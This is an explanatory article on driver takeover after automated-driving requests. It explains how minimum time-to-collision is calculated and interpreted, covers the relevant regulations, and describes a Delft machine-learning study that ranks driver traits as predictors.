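# Driver characteristics and minimum time-to-collision after a takeover request in conditionally automated driving

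## What happens when an automated car asks its driver to take over

In conditionally automated driving, the car does all the steering, accelerating and braking under set conditions, usually on a motorway, and the driver may look away from the road. When the car nears the limit of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request, and the driver must take control again, often within seconds. Since about 2010, a growing number of researchers have studied what happens after the request. A common measure of how close the driver came to a crash is the minimum time-to-collision (minimum TTC), the shortest time to impact reached between the request and the end of the evasive manoeuvre. Drivers who face the same obstacle differ in their minimum TTC, and researchers have asked whether age, driving experience, use of assistance systems, trust in automation or manner of taking over can explain the differences.

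Conditionally automated driving is Level 3 on a scale published by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. The scale runs from Level 0, where the human does everything, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. Level 2 is what most people know as assisted driving. The car can steer and keep its distance from the traffic ahead, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and step in without waiting for a warning. The UN regulation on driver control assistance systems (text on EUR-Lex) places such systems at Level 2 because they perform only parts of the control task. Whether the driver must watch the road distinguishes Level 2 from Level 3 better than whether the driver must hold the wheel, since some Level 2 cars also let the driver release it. In its press release *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, BMW Group promised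 drivers that they could take their hands off the wheel and also turn their attention away from the road for a while. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to safety within its set conditions, with no human as a fallback.

Taking over is hard because a Level 3 driver is allowed to look away from the road. A Level 2 driver who is supervising the car properly already knows where nearby vehicles are. A Level 3 driver may have been watching a film for twenty minutes and has to rebuild that knowledge, which psychologists call situation awareness, while the car travels another two or three hundred metres.

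### One takeover from start to finish

For example, a car may be travelling at 120 km/h towards two crashed vehicles in its lane while its driver watches a film, a typical non-driving task. When the car detects the obstruction, it issues a takeover request, which may be a sound, a light, a vibration or a combination of these. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the driver's response into stages: perceiving the signal, understanding it, choosing what to do, returning hands and feet to the wheel and pedals, and acting. A camera and an eye tracker can record the driver's eyes leaving the screen and settling on the road, the hands closing on the wheel, and then the first deliberate steering or braking. The driver then changes lanes, brakes hard or does both, and the episode ends when the car is running steadily again under manual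 control.

Three quantities describe this timeline.

- The *time budget* runs from the request to the collision that would follow if nobody acted.
- The *takeover time* runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or pedal action.
- The *takeover buffer* is what remains: time budget minus takeover time.

With a time budget of 7 seconds at 120 km/h, the request comes about 233 metres before the wreck. A driver who first acts after 3 seconds has 4 seconds, or about 133 metres, left to brake or change lanes. Some requests involve no obstacle, for instance when the lane markings run out. Researchers then measure the time budget to the point where the automation stops working.

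Identifying the "first deliberate action" requires a threshold, because placing a hand on the wheel also moves it slightly. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual threshold as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% down. Some experimenters end the measurement earlier, when the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues reject that definition because earlier experiments found that the time drivers take to get physically ready hardly changes from one scenario to another. Most of the variation seems to occur between readiness and the first deliberate input, while the driver is working out what to do.

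A large buffer does not guarantee a safe outcome, and takeover time does not measure the safety margin. A driver can steer early but still drift towards the wreck, or react late but brake hard enough to stop well short of it.

### The standard experiment

Nearly all of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected took place in driving simulators, and many follow a similar design. The participant sits in a mock-up car on a simulated motorway, hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals, while the automation drives. After the participant has spent some minutes on a non-driving task, a takeover request sounds and an obstacle blocks the lane. Gold, Happee and Bengler pooled six experiments in 2018 to model takeover time, and all six used the same scene of two crashed vehicles in the car's lane. The simulator logs wheel angle and pedal position many times a second, so researchers can read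 takeover time directly from the data. It also logs the speeds and distances from which they calculate minimum TTC.

Seven seconds is a common time budget. An earlier review by Radlmayr and Bengler judged anything shorter to be too little for a fully distracted driver, so a 7-second test is near the limit of what people can manage. This is useful to experimenters because nearly everybody would avoid the obstacle comfortably if they had a minute, leaving little to compare.

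The non-driving task is often the n-back test, a memory test from psychology. The participant hears or sees a series of items, such as digits, and must compare each new one with the item *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version, a participant given the series 4, 7, 1, 7 should respond at the second 7, because it matches the digit two places earlier. The participant has to keep the last two digits in mind and update them after each new one. Raising *n* makes the test harder without changing anything else about it. A spoken n-back occupies memory but leaves the eyes and hands free, while an on-screen version also occupies the eyes.

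An n-back test puts every participant under roughly the same mental load at the moment of the request, which a film or a chat can't guarantee. But it is less realistic, because people do not play memory games on the motorway. Drivers can also abandon the test instantly, whereas they have to put a phone down first. Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices and visual tasks went with longer takeover times, so results from a spoken n-back test may well overstate how well drivers take over when they are holding something, as they would be in practice.

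Sample size is a more serious weakness for studying driver characteristics. Many of the studies in that collection had about 20 participants, which can be enough to compare two conditions that every participant goes through but is a small sample for comparing drivers with one another. With 20 drivers, the correlation between a trait and an outcome has to exceed roughly 0.44 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, and few personal characteristics predict behaviour that well.

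### How widely takeover times vary

Across 520 values from 129 studies, mean takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Liang and colleagues describe these values as 520 takeover cases, but each is the mean or median of a whole experimental condition. The studies cover Level 2 automation as well as Level 3.

Most of that range comes from differences in experimental set-up rather than differences between drivers. Near the top, Politis and colleagues had the car count down from 60 seconds, and participants, who had no reason to hurry, took 19.8 seconds on average. Near the bottom, de Winter and colleagues had people brake when they saw a red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds. Even within the usual short time budgets, drivers take longer when they have more time. Eriksson and Stanton reviewed 25 studies in 2017 and gave the mean takeover time for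 each of the four most common budgets. The buffers below are each budget minus its mean takeover time.

| Time budget (s) | Mean takeover time (s) | Mean takeover buffer (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.86 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 2.69 | 3.31 |
| 7 | 3.04 | 3.96 |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over took more than twice as long as drivers given 3, though presumably they were no less capable. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so quickly. A driver may be slow because they are struggling, or because they have looked up, seen enough room and decided to check the mirrors.

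The spread of takeover times within a single condition is better evidence that individual differences matter. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no secondary task in medium traffic took 3.32 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. With a 7-second time budget, the average driver would have 3.68 seconds left, while a driver one standard deviation slower, who would need 4.76 seconds on the same road with the same warning, would have 2.24. The distributions also have a long tail of slow responses, and in the studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 12% above the median. A warning timed for the average driver would leave the slowest drivers short of time, so Liang and colleagues argue for time budgets that adapt to the driver.

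Differences between drivers in the same condition may be due to chance rather than stable traits. Each participant may have done only one takeover, and a driver who was slow once may have happened to be looking in the wrong place. To show that a trait affects the outcome, researchers need either repeated takeovers by the same people or a link between the outcome and something measured separately, such as age or a questionnaire score.

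Times measured in simulators may not apply on the road either. Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Liang and colleagues used those data to calculate an average time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from published experiments.

### Where such cars are on sale, and under what rules

Level 3 cars became harder to buy in 2026. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that Mercedes-Benz had offered Drive Pilot since 2022 and that BMW had offered Personal Pilot L3, which cost an extra €6,000 and worked only up to 60 km/h, since March 2024. Drive Pilot eventually reached 95 km/h in Germany. In April, S&P Global (2026) reported that BMW was dropping its system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P expected Mercedes to drop Drive Pilot from the S-Class and EQS. BMW blames weak demand but continues development, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits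 People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. In the United States, General Motors plans an eyes-off system, starting with an updated 2028 Cadillac, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*. China gave two Level 3 models conditional approval in 2025. Volkswagen's Chinese arm has a test permit in the city of Hefei and is aiming for deliveries in 2027, according to Lambert (2026) in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

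UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, contains the main international rules for these motorway systems. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. The first version capped the speed at 60 km/h. The amended text (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023) allows up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

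The regulation requires the car to keep driving after it issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the legal text). Any film or game on the built-in screens stops at once, and the warning must escalate within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre (a controlled stop with hazard lights) no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began. The stop may begin immediately if the car or the system has a severe failure. If a collision becomes imminent at any stage, the car must brake as hard as necessary or, where appropriate, steer clear.

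Those 10 seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for an unresponsive driver to take over, not a guaranteed time budget. When an unexpected obstacle appears, the car issues the request on detecting it, however near it is. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand if the driver never reacts. At a steady 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres during the 10-second wait and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at the regulation's normal limit of 4 m/s². The request must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead, which is about 14.5 seconds at that speed and twice the time budget of the standard experiment.

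A lane blocked 7 seconds ahead is thus much more like the rare surprise than the routine handover. In the usual simulator version, only the driver can prevent the crash, whereas an approved car must also try to prevent it. The simulator setup is useful for comparing drivers because the automation does not mask their mistakes, but it makes the experiments a poor guide to how often approved cars would crash.

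Regulation 157 also requires the car to monitor its driver. The system must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is unavailable, the system warns them and must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds of the warning starting. It also issues one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

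China will have a comparable duty from 1 July 2027, when its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 takes effect. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Level 3 systems must be able to monitor the driver's ability to take over, as 蔺 (2026) reported in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. The UN checks concern the driver's condition in the last half-minute. They can establish that someone is awake, belted in and facing the right way, but two people who pass them equally well may still need very different amounts of time to take over.

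## How minimum time-to-collision is calculated and what changes it

Crashes are rare in takeover experiments, even when drivers have only 7 seconds to take over, so researchers need a way to grade the takeovers that end without a crash. They use time-to-collision (TTC), which Hayward (1972) proposed in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* as a measure of danger for detecting near misses objectively. Hayward defined TTC as the time two vehicles would need to collide "if they continue at their present speed and on the same path".

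Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time left before impact if the vehicle keeps its current speed and path. Drivers usually brake or steer during a takeover, so researchers recalculate TTC at every instant and take the smallest value as the minimum TTC. For a stationary obstacle, TTC equals the time budget at the moment of the request, then falls by one second every second until the driver brakes or steers.

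### From the definition to a formula

For a stationary obstacle the calculation is a single division:

TTC = d / v

Here d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the car's speed. A car 50 metres from a wreck and travelling at 25 metres per second has a TTC of 2 seconds.

If the vehicle ahead is moving, v is the closing speed, the difference between the two speeds. When the gap is steady or growing, TTC is usually set to infinity because no collision is predicted, and *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (2026) follows this convention. A car travelling dangerously close behind another at the same speed therefore has an infinite TTC.

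*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) used the moving version. Participants took over at 80 km/h behind a lead car that, in the critical scenarios, started braking just as the request sounded. Suppose the lead car is 44 metres ahead and brakes at 4 m/s², the hardest braking in the study, while the driver behind does nothing. TTC starts at infinity, then falls to 4.5 seconds after two seconds of braking and 2.2 seconds after three. The cars collide 4.7 seconds after the braking begins, so only 1.7 seconds remain at the three-second mark. The simple formula overestimates the time left because it leaves out the lead car's continued braking.

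A second version of TTC includes acceleration. Happee, Gold and colleagues (2017), in *Take-over performance in evasive manoeuvres*, calculated it for a stationary obstacle, on the assumption that the car keeps its present acceleration instead of its present speed. In t seconds, a car with speed v and acceleration a covers vt + ½at². Setting that distance equal to d and solving for t gives:

TTC with acceleration = (√(v² + 2ad) − v) / a

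The acceleration a is negative when the car is braking. When a is zero, the formula would divide by zero, so d / v replaces it. At 120 km/h and 233 metres from an obstacle, a car slowing very gently, at 0.4 m/s², has a TTC of 7.3 seconds by this formula and 7.0 seconds by d / v.

The second version is undefined when the car brakes hard enough to stop before the obstacle, which happens when the deceleration exceeds v² / (2d). The number under the square root is then negative, so no value of t fits. At 120 km/h and 233 metres from the obstacle, the limit is only 2.4 m/s². In the simulator that Happee and colleagues used, drivers reached this limit by pressing the brake pedal little more than a tenth of the way, so the value often became undefined and then defined again during a single takeover.

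### Two drivers who act at the same moment

If a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) and the time budget is 7 seconds, the takeover request comes 194 metres before the obstacle. In this example, two drivers first act after 2 seconds, when 139 metres remain and TTC is 5 seconds, and both have left the lane after 4.5 seconds.

The first driver only steers. The speed stays the same, so TTC keeps falling by one second every second. It reaches 2.5 seconds as the car leaves the lane, 69 metres from the obstacle.

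The second driver brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds before changing lanes. The speed drops from 100 to 71 km/h, and the car covers 48 metres while braking instead of the 56 it would cover at a constant 100 km/h. When the driver releases the brake, 91 metres remain and TTC is 4.6 seconds. Half a second later, the car leaves the lane with 81 metres remaining and TTC at its minimum of 4.1 seconds.

Both drivers have a takeover time of 2 seconds and a takeover buffer of 5 seconds, but their minimum TTCs differ by 1.6 seconds. Most of the difference comes from the second driver's lower speed, since that driver is only 12 metres further from the obstacle when leaving the lane.

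TTC kept falling while the second driver braked, but more slowly. It rises only when a driver brakes harder than v² / d, which is twice the deceleration needed to stop in front of the obstacle. In this example, 2.8 m/s² would be enough to stop in time, but TTC rises only above 5.6 m/s². Under the version of TTC that includes acceleration, the second driver was not on course for a collision at any point during the two seconds of braking.

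A few variations on the example show how much each change is worth.

| What the driver does | First action (s) | Leaves the lane (s) | Minimum TTC (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only steers | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Only steers, but acts a second earlier | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Only steers, but crosses a second faster | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Brakes for two seconds, then changes lanes | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Brakes in the same way, but acts a second later | 3.0 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

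The driver in the last row takes a second longer than the driver in the first row both to act and to leave the lane, but finishes with a slightly larger margin.

In the data that Happee and colleagues analysed, two groups of drivers also had different minimum TTCs despite almost equal takeover times. One group took over from automation after a spoken memory test, and the other after a visual search task on a screen below the centre console. Their mean times to first steering or braking were 2.40 and 2.41 seconds, but mean minimum TTC was significantly shorter after the visual task (1.94 seconds) than after the memory test (2.37 seconds). The groups did not differ reliably on any other steering or braking measure, so it is unclear when the visually distracted drivers lost the time.

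### What a higher minimum can cost

A driver can raise the minimum TTC by acting earlier, by braking or by leaving the lane sooner. Acting earlier is the least problematic. The minimum cannot exceed the TTC at the driver's first action, which is roughly the takeover buffer, so a quicker response raises this upper limit.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) tested this relationship in a simulator with the same speed and time budget as the example above. Minimum TTC generally rose with the takeover buffer, but it did not differ significantly between buffers of 4, 5 and 6 seconds. Maximum deceleration kept falling as the buffer grew. A plausible explanation is that drivers with plenty of time use some of it to make a gentler manoeuvre, so their minimum TTC stops improving even though they are no worse at taking over.

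The effect of braking is harder to interpret. A long minimum TTC sometimes reflects an abrupt stop that the driver found unpleasant, so Liang and colleagues, in their 2026 review, consider the measure potentially misleading when used alone. Braking also affects comparisons between groups, because a group that habitually brakes more, as older drivers may, can have a longer minimum TTC without reacting any sooner.

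*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) points out that hard braking also puts pressure on the vehicles behind and so increases the risk of a crash. In the worked example, suppose another car is following one second behind the braking driver, also at 100 km/h. If its driver has not slowed by the time the braking driver leaves the lane, the TTC between the two cars has dropped to about 2 seconds. The braking driver's own minimum TTC, which is calculated only against the obstacle, is a comfortable 4.1 seconds.

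Leaving the lane sooner requires sharper steering. With a 2-metre-wide car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, the driver must move 2.75 metres sideways to get the whole car across the line. Doing this in 2.5 seconds takes a steady sideways acceleration of about 0.9 m/s², and doing it in 1.5 seconds takes about 2.4 m/s². Happee and colleagues cite track tests of drivers passing a slower car, in which sideways acceleration was about 1.4 m/s² when drivers steered at the last moment they normally would, and about 2.5 m/s² when they steered as late as possible. In the time-budget experiment, drivers who finished their evasive action within a second of first responding performed worse, which Liang and colleagues put down to rushed control or overreaction.

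The new lane may also be occupied. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) uses a two-dimensional TTC to measure the danger between a car changing lanes and the vehicles around it. This method projects each vehicle's rectangular outline forward at its current speed and heading, and calculates when two outlines would first overlap. The minimum TTC was below 2 seconds in 41% of lane changes that followed an encounter with a crash, 16% of mandatory lane changes (such as those needed to reach an exit), and 9% of lane changes made by choice. A driver who swerves around a wreck into a small gap could have a minimum TTC below 2 seconds to a vehicle in the new lane and still have a high minimum TTC to the wreck.

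### When is a car still on a colliding path?

Once the driver begins to steer, "on the same path" becomes hard to apply, because the car may still be in the blocked lane but already pointing past the obstacle. Researchers have to decide when to stop counting the obstacle, and this decision affects the minimum time-to-collision more than the choice between the two formulas.

Happee and colleagues tested several definitions on the same data, which combined two earlier experiments from one high-end moving-base simulator. In both experiments, drivers approached a blocked motorway lane at 120 km/h with a time budget of 7 seconds, or 5 seconds in some trials. Some participants were driving manually when the obstacle appeared, and others had to take over from automation. The researchers analysed 243 events, 77 in manual driving and 166 after automation. They excluded events in which the driver made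 no evasive manoeuvre, passed the obstacle on the hard shoulder or switched the automation back on before passing.

Under the first definition, based on lane position, the obstacle counts until the entire front of the car is in the new lane. Under the second, based on heading, it counts only until a straight line along the car's current heading would miss it. The obstacle can stop counting much earlier under the second definition, because a turn of less than 2 degrees is enough from 100 metres away. On a typical path that Happee and colleagues plotted, the car's heading cleared the obstacle from 37 metres away, but its front was fully in the new lane only 14 metres before the obstacle. At 80 km/h, the minimum time-to-collision would be 0.6 seconds under the first definition and 1.7 seconds under the second.

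They calculated each definition with and without acceleration. The table gives mean minimum TTC in seconds for each group of drivers.

| Group | Events | By lane position | By lane position, with acceleration | By heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, memory test | 62 | 2.87 | 2.83 | 4.46 |
| Automated, memory test | 61 | 2.37 | 2.34 | 4.04 |
| Automated, visual task | 62 | 1.94 | 1.99 | 3.48 |
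| Manual, no task | 15 | 2.39 | 2.42 | 4.03 |
| Automated, visual task (other experiment) | 43 | 1.73 | 1.72 | 3.10 |

Including acceleration changes the group means by at most 0.05 seconds, because drivers had usually finished braking by the time they were closest to the obstacle. Switching from lane position to heading adds about 1.5 seconds on average, far more than the difference between manual and automated driving in any row.

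The calculation method has an even larger effect on the number of apparent near misses. When calculated by lane position, the minimum time-to-collision was between 0 and 1 second in 21% of the 243 events, or roughly 51. When calculated by heading, it fell in that range in only 1.7% of the same events, or about four.

The heading-based version is closer to Hayward's wording, but Happee and colleagues recommend using lane position. Real cars often lack precise enough heading data, and on a bend the calculation must also account for the car's turning, which can produce projected paths that leave the road. They concede that lane position may be somewhat conservative. That seems right, because a car that is mostly in the next lane and still moving across is in less danger than one heading straight for the wreck with the same TTC.

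A greater concern is that other researchers seldom state their choice. Happee and colleagues scanned earlier studies of evasive manoeuvres, lane changes and cut-ins on motorways and found that most reported a minimum TTC without defining a colliding path.

### Steering precision and impact speed

Minimum TTC is a poor measure of how accurately a driver steers. Suppose two cars leave the blocked lane at the same speed and the same distance from the wreck. One can then pass the wreck with a metre to spare while the other drifts back to within a few centimetres of it, and their minimum TTCs will still be identical, because the measurement ended before either car drew level with the wreck.

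Happee and colleagues measured obstacle clearance, the smallest distance between the car's path and the obstacle, as well as minimum time-to-collision (TTC). Mean clearance was 0.96 metres for the manual drivers with the memory test, 0.98 for the automated group with the same test and 0.95 for the automated group with the visual task. The groups' mean minimum TTCs ranged from 2.87 down to 1.94 seconds. The drivers who came from automation acted later but steered about as precisely, which minimum TTC alone could not have shown. Clearance correlated only moderately with minimum TTC, and Happee and colleagues recommend reporting both.

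The clearance figures should be read with some caution because the simulator projected its scenery onto a dome without stereo vision, which would have made the last half-metre to the obstacle difficult for anybody to judge. Drivers passed within that distance in 14% of events, but this may not reflect recklessness.

TTC also doesn't depend on how severe a collision would be. A car 10 metres from an obstacle at 18 km/h has a TTC of 2 seconds, and so does a car 56 metres away at 100 km/h, although the second has about 31 times as much kinetic energy for the same mass. Four drivers in the 243 events hit the obstacle, so their minimum TTC was zero. Two of them had first stopped safely just in front of it. The simulated car had no reverse gear, so they tried to squeeze past at low speed and clipped the obstacle. In real traffic this would probably dent a wing, but it gets the same minimum TTC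 as a full-speed crash.

Those four crashes also show why researchers use minimum TTC despite its faults. All four happened after automated driving, but with such small numbers the difference from manual driving was not significant (p = 0.3). Minimum TTCs below 1 second, based on lane position, were significantly more common after automation (p = 0.02). By counting near misses, Happee and colleagues detected a difference that would have required a far larger experiment to detect from crashes alone. They call for data from everyday driving to establish whether a given drop in minimum TTC corresponds to a given rise in crash risk.

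### Where researchers draw the line

To count risky takeovers, researchers must decide which values are too low. Happee and colleagues quote thresholds from a handbook on driver assistance. Below about 0.6 seconds, swerving clear is physically impossible. Below 1 second, drivers cannot manage it in practice. Below 1.6 seconds it is dangerous, while at 2.5 seconds drivers "feel no danger". The first threshold comes from calculation and the others from tests of drivers' performance and their own judgements. As a rough check of the physical limit, a car accelerating sideways at 10 m/s², close to the limit of tyre grip, moves about 1.8 metres in 0.6 seconds, which is nearly its own width.

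Other studies use different thresholds. Peng and colleagues classed a takeover as high risk if the minimum was below 1.5 seconds. *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* uses 2 seconds to separate risky from safe interactions and 1 second for serious conflicts. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025), which concerns simulated traffic at junctions, sets its threshold for concern at 4 seconds. The driver in the worked example who only steered had a minimum of 2.5 seconds, which is above all of these thresholds except the 4-second one.

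The handbook's thresholds also describe the last moment at which a driver can begin to evade, whereas minimum TTC by lane position is taken at the end of the manoeuvre, when the car has already crossed the line. A driver with a minimum TTC of 0.9 seconds may have started steering with 3 seconds left, so the low minimum does not show that the driver was past the point where evasion is practicable. A driver who is still in the lane and has not yet reacted with 0.9 seconds left is almost certain to crash.

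A threshold also discards information. With a cut-off of 1.5 seconds, minimums of 1.4 and 1.6 seconds fall into different classes, while 1.4 and 0.2 seconds fall into the same one. Driver traits are likely to have small effects, so when studying them it is usually better to keep the measured values and also report the share below a threshold.

### Where the measurement ends, and why it matters for comparing studies

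All these experimenters start measuring at the takeover request, but they stop at different points. Happee and colleagues stop when the car is clear of the collision path, by whichever definition they are testing. Liang and colleagues stop at the lane change in both of their 2025 experiments. Peng and colleagues take the lowest value in the whole takeover, which suits a lead car that may stay in front throughout. Radlmayr (2020), in *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, assesses performance until the driver has passed the system limit, the point that the automation could not handle.

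A longer window needs an extra rule about which obstacles count. If the wreck counted until the car drew level with it, the distance would shrink to zero and every driver would score zero, however well they had avoided it. A window that ends at the lane change also needs a precise endpoint, because changing lanes takes time. The steer-only driver's minimum, for example, would be 3.3 seconds if the window ended when the front wheel touched the line, and 2.5 seconds if it ended 0.8 seconds later, when the whole car was across.

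The experimental design also affects the values. For a stationary obstacle, a study with a 5-second budget cannot produce a minimum above 5 seconds unless the car slows slightly before the driver acts, whereas one with a 7-second budget can. In the data from Happee and colleagues, minimum TTC by lane position rose by 0.19 seconds with each additional event a participant experienced. An average over many takeovers per person will therefore look safer than an average of first attempts, even if the drivers are equally good. Excluding drivers who never changed lanes can also distort the results, because it may remove some of the most cautious people along with some of the least responsive.

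Two studies could therefore report mean minimum times-to-collision of 2.4 and 4.0 seconds even if their drivers did not differ. The automated memory-test group had almost exactly these means under the two path definitions. Before pooling raw values, a researcher would have to match the studies on path definition, measurement window, time budget and type of obstacle, and know how each study scored crashes and complete stops.

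Studies also differ in which measure they use. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes in the literature and found no generally accepted criterion. One proposed remedy is to combine several indicators, as in the takeover performance score Radlmayr describes, which covers vehicle guidance, mental processing and the driver's own rating. Radlmayr says the score needs more testing before it could replace the individual measures. A combined score would also make it harder to tell whether a driver did well by reacting early, braking hard or steering accurately.

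Comparisons within a single study are much safer because the same definitions apply to every driver. In the regression by Happee and colleagues, automation lowered the minimum time-to-collision by 0.89 seconds when it was defined by lane position and by 1.10 seconds when it was defined by heading. The two definitions give very different values for how close drivers came to the obstacle, but under both, drivers came closer after automation, and by a roughly similar amount. A difference between older and younger drivers in one experiment can therefore be informative even when the average margin in that experiment is not comparable with those in other experiments.

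## The Delft study that ranked driver traits as predictors

Comparing drivers within one experiment avoids mismatched definitions, but ranking traits also requires measuring many of them in the same people. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance* (2025), Liang and colleagues recorded 14 driver traits at Delft University of Technology, used a machine-learning model to predict each takeover's minimum TTC, and ranked eight of the traits by their contribution to the predictions. Distance driven in the past year came first and age second. However, the differences between the eight are small, and the published results do not show whether the model would work for drivers who were not in its training data.

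### Nine takeovers each

The 57 participants, 33 men and 24 women, were aged 18 to 72. They had to be able to drive without glasses, presumably because they wore eye-tracking glasses during the experiment. The simulator did not move and showed a two-lane motorway on three screens.

After a ten-minute practice drive, each participant did nine takeovers at 100 km/h. Before each one, the car drove itself for 30 to 60 seconds while the participant did an on-screen n-back test that used the positions of a blue box instead of digits. Three beeps and a text message then announced the takeover request. Two crashed vehicles were ahead, and the time budget was the usual 7 seconds. The participant pressed a button to enable manual control, moved into the left lane, passed the crashed vehicles and handed control back to the car.

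Each participant did nine takeovers, one for each combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three levels of the n-back test (0, 1 and 2). The order varied between participants so that practice would not favour any combination.

This produced 513 takeovers. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 because the participant took control too early or forgot the button, and another 31 because of incomplete questionnaires or faulty equipment, which left 466. These probably came from 55 drivers. In a companion study of the same experiment, *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) dropped all 18 takeovers by two people who had not completed their questionnaires, and the average traits published for the main study also fit a group of 55. With or without those two people, each driver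 contributed about eight takeovers on average.

Participants answered the questions about their traits after the ninth takeover. The 14 traits were age, gender, years of driving, distance driven in the past 12 months, days driven per week, general driving skill, takeover skill, assistance-system use, attitude to risk, trust in the automation and four takeover styles (reckless, anxious, angry and patient).

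Participants answered after the takeovers, which may have influenced their answers. This problem is clearest for takeover skill, where participants rated statements such as "I reacted to takeover requests fast". Someone who had just comfortably avoided nine crashes would tend to agree. Such an answer partly describes the result the model is supposed to predict, and no carmaker could collect it before a driver's first takeover. Age and distance driven do not have this weakness.

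### How the model makes a prediction

Liang and colleagues used XGBoost, a program that builds gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver is over 50, and makes one prediction for each final group. Boosting adds many small trees in sequence, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones.

Suppose the average minimum TTC is 2.5 seconds, and the model starts by predicting 2.5 for everyone. The first tree splits the drivers at age 50, because the older group's margins turn out to be 0.4 seconds longer than predicted. The program adds only part of this correction, say a quarter, so that it does not overreact to a chance pattern. The prediction for older drivers becomes 2.6 seconds. The next tree works on the errors that remain and might split the drivers by distance driven. In general:

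new prediction = previous prediction + correction from the next tree

Boosted trees can pick up relationships that a simple correlation would miss, for instance if age mattered only among people who seldom drive. But they can also pick up chance patterns, especially in a sample of only 57 people.

Liang and colleagues tested their model on data they had not used to build it, through ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, built the model on nine, predicted the tenth, and rotated until they had predicted every part once. They repeated this procedure 100 times. Their main measure of accuracy was the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error. It is in seconds, like minimum TTC, and gives extra weight to large errors.

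Feature importance measures how much the model relied on each trait. Each split in a tree reduces the model's error, and a trait's importance is the total reduction from splits on that trait divided by the total from all splits. The importances therefore sum to 1.

A SHAP value describes a single prediction instead. It is the number of seconds by which one trait moved that prediction above or below the average. Because the effect of a trait can depend on which other traits the model already has, the calculation averages over every order in which the traits could be added. With two traits there are only two orders, so an example is easy to work through. Suppose the model's prediction for one driver is:

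- 2.5 seconds with no information about the driver
- 2.9 seconds with age alone
- 2.6 seconds with distance driven alone
- 3.2 seconds with both

Age adds 0.4 seconds if it comes first (2.9 − 2.5) and 0.6 if it comes second (3.2 − 2.6), so its SHAP value is the average, 0.5 seconds. Distance adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its SHAP value is 0.2. The two values add up to the 0.7-second difference between this driver's prediction and the average prediction. With eight traits, each SHAP value is still an average, but over 40,320 possible orders.

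### The eight traits

Liang and colleagues used significance tests to select eight of the 14 traits, then built a model from those eight. Liang's later doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), repeats the analysis with the same numbers and adds the directions for reckless and angry style. The table combines both sources. Its last column ranks the traits by their overall effect on the predictions, from largest to smallest, as shown in the thesis's SHAP plot.

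| Trait | Feature importance | Longer minimum TTC went with | Order by SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven in past year | 0.173 | No single direction | 1 |
| Age | 0.154 | Greater age | 2 |
| Reckless style | 0.139 | More reckless | 8 |
| Angry style | 0.117 | More angry | 4 |
| Takeover skill (self-rated) | 0.117 | No single direction | 7 |
| Assistance-system use | 0.112 | Less use | 5 |
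| Anxious style | 0.103 | Less anxious | 3 |
| Trust in the automation | 0.084 | More trust | 6 |

Distance driven and takeover skill have no consistently positive or negative association with minimum time-to-collision, because drivers who scored low on them split into two groups, one with shorter times and one with longer times.

If all eight traits were equally important in predicting minimum TTC, each would have an importance of 0.125. The highest value is about 1.4 times that and the lowest about two-thirds of it, so importance is spread fairly evenly. Some of the study's other rankings are much less even. In the model of how satisfied drivers were with their takeovers, their rating of their own capability had an importance of 0.551, more than half the total.

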